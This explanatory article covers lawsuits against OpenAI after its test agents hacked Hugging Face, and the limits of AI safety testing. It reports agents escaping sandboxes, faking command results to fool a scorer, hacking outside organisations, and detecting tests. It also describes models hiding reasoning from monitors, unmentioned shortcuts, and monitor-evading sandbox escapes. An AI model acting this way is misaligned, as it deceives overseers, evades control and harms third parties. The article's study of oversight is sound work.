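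The agents' most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Early news reports described the attack as a search for the test's answers, but the investigators found that the agents had taken only about four hours to work out how to generate answers. The agents spent most of their effort making the cheating look legitimate, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got each answer. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent deliberately faked command results, though all the fakes that the investigators saw were easy to spot.

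The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did and why. It doesn't establish whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards worked and how it planned to fix them. METR and Redwood took no payment, and they didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

### What California alleges

The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. In the complaint, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Attorney General blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety.

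OpenAI's reports support part of the claim about foreseeability. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents moving through the network, and the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

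OpenAI's technical report says these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post from the same day says they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault. OpenAI adds that the people who led the response to the July crash didn't know about the message board. This probably won't help it much in court, because the law usually treats what employees learn in their work as known to the company.

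These warnings were unusually specific, even allowing that warnings look clearer in hindsight and that a large company receives many false alarms. They concerned agents getting out of the same kind of sandbox, through the same internal system, only weeks earlier.

The state also has a good argument that a suitable precaution was available. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests behind the attack. When OpenAI ran its newer monitoring system on the records, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The missing monitoring looks a lot like the missing radios on the tugs. A defence lawyer would point out that OpenAI had improved the monitor after studying this incident, so the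 version available in July might have missed it.

The complaint is less convincing where it faults OpenAI for "deliberately" removing safeguards during experiments, because removing refusals is a normal part of measuring what a model can do. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But a test under those conditions would reveal little about what the models could do for an attacker who had stolen their weights. Monitoring and isolation can stop an attack without hiding the models' abilities. The stronger argument is therefore that OpenAI removed one kind of protection without strengthening the others.

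The deception claim depends on what OpenAI had promised. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that experimental testing took place under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI concedes that its reasoning monitors weren't running on these tests. The state will have a strong case if it can produce a clear promise that covered internal tests, but if the promises were about ChatGPT as customers use it, OpenAI can argue that they were true.

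The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The count is hard to interpret without a definition of "loss of control", which might mean anything from one forbidden web request to hundreds of agents taking over servers. A company will also find more incidents if it monitors its agents closely. But if the state can show that OpenAI knew of 80 comparable incidents and told the public about a third of them, that would support the claim that its statements were misleading.

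The complaint and OpenAI's published account differ on how the company learned that it had lost control of its agents. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own claim, it learned this only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's August account, the company's own alert led to the discovery, and OpenAI then notified Hugging Face. The difference matters for judging how well the company's monitoring worked. In both versions, OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its agents until days after the attack began.

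### OpenAI's answer and what the state wants

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also cited the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, and said the company had dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office.

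Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, so the problem is wider than OpenAI. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, showing that other companies failed in the same way isn't a complete defence. It also doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what OpenAI itself said.

The state complains that OpenAI withheld details of the incidents, but the company and the Attorney General give opposite accounts of how cooperative it has been. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigations.

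California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the alleged nuisance. It also wants civil penalties, the return of any improperly obtained money, and any profits from the practices. The orders could matter most. For example, a judge could require a monitor on every test in which agents use tools, or an outside check of each sandbox before testing resumes. OpenAI says it has already made many such changes voluntarily, but a court order would make them harder to drop later because violating it could put the company in contempt of court.

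### Does the suit rely on SB 53?

The complaint doesn't cite SB 53 in its caption or introduction. The state could still rely on the statute indirectly by arguing that OpenAI violated SB 53 and that the violation was an "unlawful" business practice under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers violations of almost any other law.

In the introduction, the state comes closest to such an argument when it accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which might include the framework that SB 53 makes binding. But the state makes this accusation to show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, which it can argue without SB 53. The state may therefore be relying on SB 53 indirectly, but neither the caption nor the introduction establishes that.

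The state may have chosen general law because SB 53 fits the attack badly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack as a critical safety incident, since nobody died or got hurt and the damage wasn't catastrophic. KQED adds that the statute excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this reason is more doubtful, because the exclusion is for tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym tests hacking.

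The state might have argued that the agents' fake command results were deception aimed at OpenAI's controls, which can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt. That argument would be difficult to make because METR and Redwood found that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer and seldom seemed motivated to deceive people.

A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would face disputes over the framework's vague wording and over which of the company's two documents is binding. Under general law, the state can compare OpenAI's public assurances with its conduct without settling either dispute.

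The remedies also differ. SB 53 provides for fines, but the state wants to change how OpenAI tests. Judges have well-established powers to order such changes under the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law. They can also draw on decades of earlier cases under those laws, whereas no court has yet interpreted SB 53's duties.

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had signalled this approach in September, when he said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, data security, privacy and other subjects, according to a summary of a Politico report in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). According to the same summary, a binding agreement from 2025, when Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring, required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The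 state may therefore have another way to enforce OpenAI's promises.

Other states have relied on general powers, and most of them have no frontier AI statute to use. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

### What is $2,500 multiplied by?

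California is asking for a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends almost entirely on what a court counts as a violation. The table shows some possibilities. Only the first number comes from the complaint, and the others are invented.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
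| A misleading public statement | 50 | $250,000 |
| A misled customer | 10,000 | $50 million |
| A misled customer | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

If each of the 80 incidents counted as a violation, the total penalty would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's $1 million maximum for one violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about four minutes. OpenAI could also argue that the incidents all came from one testing programme and were therefore one business practice.

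California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled. The state's Supreme Court did this in 1973, in a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, rather than counting each false statement. In 2022, however, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The trial judge had counted each piece of marketing material as a violation and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each.

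To count customers, the state would have to connect them to a misleading statement. Most people who use ChatGPT to plan a holiday have probably never read OpenAI's claims about its test sandboxes. Business customers who asked about security before signing a contract would be easier to count. Even then, $2,500 is the maximum, and judges consider how serious the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford.

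The deception claim still carries much more financial risk than the incidents themselves.

### Florida's complaint about ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Its case concerns the product that the public uses. The state's claims include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot's effects on users, according to Boone.

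The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) opens by alleging that OpenAI carelessly released ChatGPT despite knowing its dangers, and that the chatbot helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. It contrasts these harms with OpenAI's marketing. For example, it alleges that OpenAI told parents the product was safe for teenagers and ran advertisements that didn't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

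The opening names no test that OpenAI should have run. But if a company may call a product safe for teenagers only when that is true, the company needs evidence from how teenagers actually use the product. For a chatbot, this would include long, emotional conversations over weeks as well as single dangerous questions. Testing whether the model can help make a virus, the kind of danger most safety frameworks cover, would not provide that evidence.

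Some of Florida's evidence is weak. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the complaint cites a study in which about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about world events contained errors. The figure covers several companies' chatbots, and giving a wrong answer about the news is very different from encouraging a suicide.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI used 1% to 2% of its computing power for safety after promising 20%, according to Tokenfeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well*. Proof of this would support a claim of deception better than a claim of negligence, because a broken promise about resources can mislead people even if the safety work was adequate. To win on negligence, Florida would have to show which precaution the missing computing power would have made possible and whom it would have protected.

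According to EPIC, a privacy nonprofit, Florida is seeking, among other things, a judgment that OpenAI breached its duty of care to the state's consumers. Such a judgment could influence testing well beyond Florida, since lawyers elsewhere would cite the court's description of what a careful company does.

### The nonprofits' case against five companies

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Their argument is much broader than California's or Florida's. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know of "no reliable method" to control their systems and therefore "must be stopped". A longer or better test would satisfy the plaintiffs only if it showed that developers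 can reliably control a model, and the plaintiffs allege that no method for doing so exists.

Much of the complaint's evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. The complaint cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI, and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

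Under Hand's formula, the value of a precaution depends on how much it would lower the risk. If the possible loss is millions of lives, even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth billions of dollars, so almost any precaution could seem justified. But Amodei's 25% concerns the future of AI as a whole, not the effect of a particular precaution. Stopping one company might lower the risk very little if the others carried on. That may be one reason to sue five companies at once, though an order from a San Francisco court would still not bind developers in China.

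An executive's prediction also doesn't prove that a company is breaking the law now. As evidence of that, the complaint alleges that AI agents, acting without human control, got into an Australian government health database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are better evidence that companies should contain their tests than that they should stop building models.

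Unlike the Attorney General, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The Unfair Competition Law has required this of private plaintiffs since 2004. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff time to respond to the practice, so the nonprofits may be able to meet it. They would still have to persuade a judge to halt an industry that state lawmakers have so far chosen to regulate mainly through disclosure.

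## Can today's tests show that a model is safe?

Today's tests can give good reasons to think a model is safe enough for a particular use, but they can't prove it. For the most capable models, some of those reasons are getting weaker. What the tests need to show depends on why the company expects no harm. It may believe that the model can't do the harm, that the model could but wouldn't, or that safeguards would stop it.

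| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it | The model fails realistic tasks even after testers try hard to draw out its ability | Testers missed a method that an attacker will find, or the model held back |
| The model wouldn't do it | The model behaves well in situations like those it will meet in use, including rare ones | The model behaves differently when it suspects a test, or the bad case is too rare to turn up |
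| Safeguards would stop it | Skilled attackers fail to beat the complete system, and monitors catch misbehaviour that testers plant | Someone finds a new attack, or the misbehaviour leaves no trace that a monitor can see |

"Wouldn't" covers both refusing a criminal's request and not misbehaving unprompted.

Companies used to argue that their models were safe mostly because the models lacked dangerous abilities. If a model can't write a working cyberattack, nobody has to ask whether it would write one or whether a filter would catch it. Now that models pass many of the tests for dangerous abilities, companies depend more on the models' behaviour and on safeguards. These are harder to test because the results have to hold in situations that nobody has tried.

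### What a low score leaves open

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but a low score doesn't show that the ability is missing, because the testers may have used the wrong method to draw it out.

Testers can gauge how much of a model's ability they have missed by checking whether its score keeps rising with extra effort. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks with a simple prompt, 35% with better tools, and 50% after engineers have worked on it for a week. The score is still rising, so 50% is a poor estimate of the model's limit. If two more weeks of work raised it only to 51%, the testers would have much better evidence that they were near the limit. Even then, someone who stole the weights could keep trying to get more out of the model for years, with tools that don't exist yet.

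A model could also do badly on a test on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR checked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI review of the model's written reasoning caught many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. This evidence is much stronger than a score alone, but it depends on the company answering honestly and on the model's written reasoning showing what the model is doing.

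### Why tests run out

Models are failing fewer of the tests that could rule out an ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

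METR needed new tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). When a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score gives little evidence of how much more it could do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate therefore could not rule out the model doing a 40-hour week's work by itself.

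Longer tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours. That could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the work of writing the tasks. If the current trend continued, models would solve around half of those tasks in about a month, as the length of task they can complete half the time rose from 27 hours to 32.

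AI systems can't yet take over writing tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these still show what models can't do, and they matter for AI research, where someone has to decide which questions are worth pursuing. But a person has to judge the answers, so the tests are slow and graders may disagree.

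The time people need for a task is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, human time barely predicted difficulty for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This unevenness matters less for today's models, because the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is close to a straight line on longer tasks.

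Even a test on which models haven't yet reached the maximum score may not show when a model has become dangerous. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 and biology, but wasn't convinced that the company's method would give advance warning of a model that overcame its predecessors' weaknesses.

### Models that notice the test

When a company accepts that its model could do serious harm but argues that it wouldn't, the evidence comes from watching the model in invented situations. Models increasingly suspect that these situations are invented. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its behaviour, in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts, according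 to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

The 96% figure makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same good test results as one that always behaves well. The figure does not measure how often the model was sure it was in a test, or how often it changed its behaviour because of it.

Testers need to know how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices. In Anthropic's method, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the readings connect awareness of a test to the model's choices. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate the direction or size of the effect. Without those estimates,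 a reader can't tell how far to discount the good results.

A model that believes a test is simulated may behave worse than it otherwise would, so it isn't obvious which way that belief skews the results. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the AISI hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked real people. When they recreated the exercise, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that can convince itself that real people are simulated could do the same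 outside a test.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both organisations know these models well, but their test results didn't settle the question.

OpenAI's newer models can often detect tests too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), and inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test. More realistic tests would help, but realism can be dangerous. A live internet connection makes a test more convincing, and it also let Mythos 5 reach people outside AISI's exercise. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic.

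### When written reasoning stops being good evidence

Many behavioural tests depend on reading what a model writes while it works through a problem. Training can easily spoil that evidence, as happened when Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone counting only the shortcuts it wrote about would have reported a large improvement. Dragan and Popa cite this as a reason Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

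The exact figures come from one run and may not carry over to other models. The direction of the result is unsurprising, though, because a model that takes a shortcut without mentioning it avoids the penalty just as well as one that doesn't take it.

Models can also now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, working this way, solved problems that would take a strong mathematics competitor about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports from AISI's research. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better than earlier ones at keeping something out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up for tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

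*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) is an OpenAI study of what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Base models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. The researchers expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. The training that makes models more useful therefore tends to weaken one of the main ways of checking them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some properties that monitoring relies on were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

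### How many clean runs are enough?

Tests can miss rare failures even if a model behaves the same in tests and in use. If the model fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate still consistent with a clean record at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

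| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A developer that runs 3,000 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million similar uses. The true number could also be zero. If the model failed more than once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 clean trials would happen less than 5% of the time.

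The calculation assumes that:

- **The trials are independent.** Running 30 scenarios 100 times each gives far less information than 3,000 different scenarios.
- **The trials resemble real use.** A model tested only in English could still fail regularly in another language. Attackers break this assumption on purpose, since they look for a failure and then repeat it.
- **Testers notice every failure.** If they miss half of them, the bound doubles.
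- **Nothing relevant changes.** A new version of the model, a new tool or a weaker filter calls for new trials. So does a model that behaves differently once it stops suspecting a test.

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how much these assumptions matter. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases of Claude breaking into other organisations' systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a series of 3,000 tests would have about a 6% chance of including at least one case. But all the known cases came from misconfigured tests built by the same outside partner, so even a million runs of properly isolated tests would not have revealed them.

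The first scan had also missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Only 9.2 million of those showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look. A rate of four in 481 million would therefore understate how often such incidents happen when they are possible, because in most of those runs the model never had the chance to cause one.

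Developers can learn more from a limited number of tests by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a situation arises once in 10,000 uses, and the model behaves well in 3,000 varied tests of it. The upper bound on the failure rate within that situation is still 0.1%, but the bound on such failures across all uses is one in 10 million. This works only for situations the developer has thought of, and only if the estimate of how often they arise is about right.

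### The case against relying on behavioural tests

In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argue that more and better tests of this kind won't solve the problem. They think governments want to know that a model has no hidden objectives, won't start slipping out of human control, and has limited ability to cause catastrophe. Behavioural tests and red-teaming reveal only what a model does while someone is watching. A model that hides an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as one that never had it, so the record can't show that the objective is absent.

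They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of a kind that can't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for measuring bias or showing that a model has an ability, but not for showing that something is absent.

The argument is strong against treating clean tests as proof of safety, but they can still be evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the tests would catch a model that had a harmful hidden objective. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has one, and that its tests would expose it half the time. A clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If the model recognises most tests, so that they would expose the objective only 5% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9.5%.

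Developers can estimate how well they would detect a hidden objective by training a model to have one and asking people who haven't been told the objective to find it. Seth and Sankarapu cite one such exercise, in which teams with tools for studying the model's internals clearly outperformed a team with less access. The estimate could be too optimistic, since an objective that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose unnoticed in training.

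The paper's premise about the law is weaker, because neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires a company to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and the EU asks for state-of-the-art evaluation. The paper rates 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments by comparing the access that each one's evidence seems to require with the access outsiders can get. It concludes that outsiders could partly verify the claims under Article 55 of the EU AI Act if companies gave them structured access, but that SB 53 presumes access that independent verifiers don't have.

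Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can satisfy a statute with its own statements. They say they are asking only whether an outsider could check the underlying claim, so their criticism applies more to companies' conclusions than to the laws' requirements. A company that rates the risk from a misaligned model as low is partly claiming that the model lacks certain dangerous traits.

### Looking inside the model

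Seth and Sankarapu want outside evaluators to study models' internals as well as their behaviour. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activations for a pattern, such as one that appears when the model is being deceptive. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another, probes showed that a model's inclination to refuse a request fell sharply partway through its reasoning, a drop that could not be seen from its answers.

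Those results are impressive, but when deception is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can still produce far more false alarms than correct detections. If 100 answers in a million were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers. The probe is useful for choosing which answers to read more closely, but it can't establish that a model is honest.

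One proposed trial would combine three kinds of evidence. A probe would look for the pattern, a second method would alter parts of the model to test whether they control the behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training would show when the pattern appeared. An independent body would set the minimum standard in advance, and the evaluator would publish the result whatever it was. Probes and small-scale versions of the second method could run in secure hardware now on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. For models above 405 billion parameters, the proposal describes the full set of tests as "aspirational", so the method isn't ready for the largest models.

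The paper identifies the strongest objection to its approach, which is that these methods might produce a new kind of fragile claim. A probe can give consistent answers while tracking the wrong thing. A company could also train its model to satisfy the probe, just as Google's penalty taught a model to stop mentioning shortcuts. The paper argues in response that three methods are harder to fool than one, and that if the trial fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask companies to support. It also says its conclusion would need substantial revision if ordinary behavioural tests began to catch hidden objectives routinely before release.

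### Monitoring and safeguards

A company doesn't have to know a model's goals if it can show that its safeguards would catch misbehavior in time. Monitoring during use also covers situations that testers didn't anticipate. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a model's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

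AISI tested monitoring by having models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for models AISI had tested before. The tested version had its safeguards off but still refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, 凤凰网科技 reports. A better sandbox would therefore have made the same monitor more useful.

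*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists claims that a company should be able to support before it relies on monitoring of its internal models. The monitors must cover every place where staff use the models, detect a model acting outside the company's control, and be trustworthy themselves. Trust is a concern because companies often build monitors from their own models, which may share the faults of the models they watch. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI failed on coverage because its reasoning monitors weren't running on the tests involved.

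Monitoring can detect a problem too late to prevent the harm. If a monitor detects within an hour that a customer is sending thousands of spam messages, the company can close the account. But if a thief copies the model's weights, an alert an hour later doesn't get them back.

### Combining the evidence

Evidence about ability, behaviour and safeguards can support a much stronger claim when combined. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company is wrong about what the model can do, a 5% chance that it is wrong about how the model behaves, and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail. If these failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.05%. But they could share a cause. A model that can detect tests might hide an ability, behave well for the testers and avoid the monitor. The chance of all three could then be as high as 5%, which is 100 times higher.

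A safety case sets out such an argument so that others can see how its parts depend on one another. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report resembles one. It makes eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist, so the overall conclusion depends heavily on its absence. Anthropic relies partly on tests of the model's behaviour to support that claim, and acknowledges as a limit of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

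Aviation regulators accept safety cases without proof that a crash is impossible. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. These differences are a good reason to demand wider safety margins for AI than for aircraft, but not to demand proof. Neither negligence law nor SB 53's exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements requires proof.

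Whether a company's conclusion is reasonable depends on how much it claims. A company can easily defend the statement that its model did not attack anyone outside the test in 3,000 varied runs, though it suspected a test in most of them, if its records support it. Those runs wouldn't be enough to support the claim that the model would not attack anyone, which is a prediction about millions of future uses.

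## Who checks a developer's own testing?

Outsiders check some of the largest developers' testing, but nearly always with the developer's permission and on agreed terms. External evaluators test the model, while auditors check whether the company did the testing it describes and whether the results support its claims. Government testers do much the same work as external evaluators but can also draw on secret information about weapons and cyberattacks.

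| Check | Access it needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | The model, ideally with its written reasoning and a version without safeguards | That the model has an ability or misbehaves in certain situations | Whether the company ran its own tests properly |
| Audit | Internal records, staff and often the company's live systems | That the company did what it says it did | Whether the model is safe, if no good test for the danger exists |
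| Government test | The model, plus the government's own knowledge of threats | That the model helps with threats that few people outside government understand | How the company uses the model internally |

Suppose a company's staff run a biology test on a model five times with different prompts, then publish only the lowest score, 40%, in the system card. An external evaluator could repeat the test and also get 40%. Only someone with access to the company's records could discover that staff had chosen the lowest of five scores.

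The EU's Code of Practice normally requires external evaluators, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Elsewhere, these checks are mostly voluntary.

### Evaluators outside the company

Small research organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio do much of the external evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users get, though a few saw models early. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts that each company negotiated separately, and some system cards didn't name them. Companies also updated their systems often without letting evaluators reassess them.

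Developers can also test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026. A competitor has the skill and computing power to do this well, but it may want to embarrass its rival, or to test it leniently in the hope of the same treatment.

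### What a common test adds

Each developer chooses its own tests, so readers can seldom compare two companies' system cards. An outside group can put every model through the same scenarios. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
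|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

No single company's system card would show a spread like this. Google's two models are almost 55 percentage points apart, so a customer who chose a model by its maker's reputation could be badly mistaken.

Small differences between scores mean less than large ones. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, but not the larger gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 63% score also doesn't imply that it would cheat on 63% of ordinary tasks, because testers usually pick situations that give a model an opportunity to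 cheat.

Gray Swan has also tested models for some of the developers it ranks, including Anthropic. A customer would want to know this, although it doesn't make the results wrong. Another weakness of a public ranking is that developers may train their models to do well on it.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Anthropic gave it a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, but the institute had no power to stop the release.

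Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI's testers could take over a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with text that hijacked the agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

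President Trump expanded federal testing with an executive order on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the government asks companies for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Companies can decline, and the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

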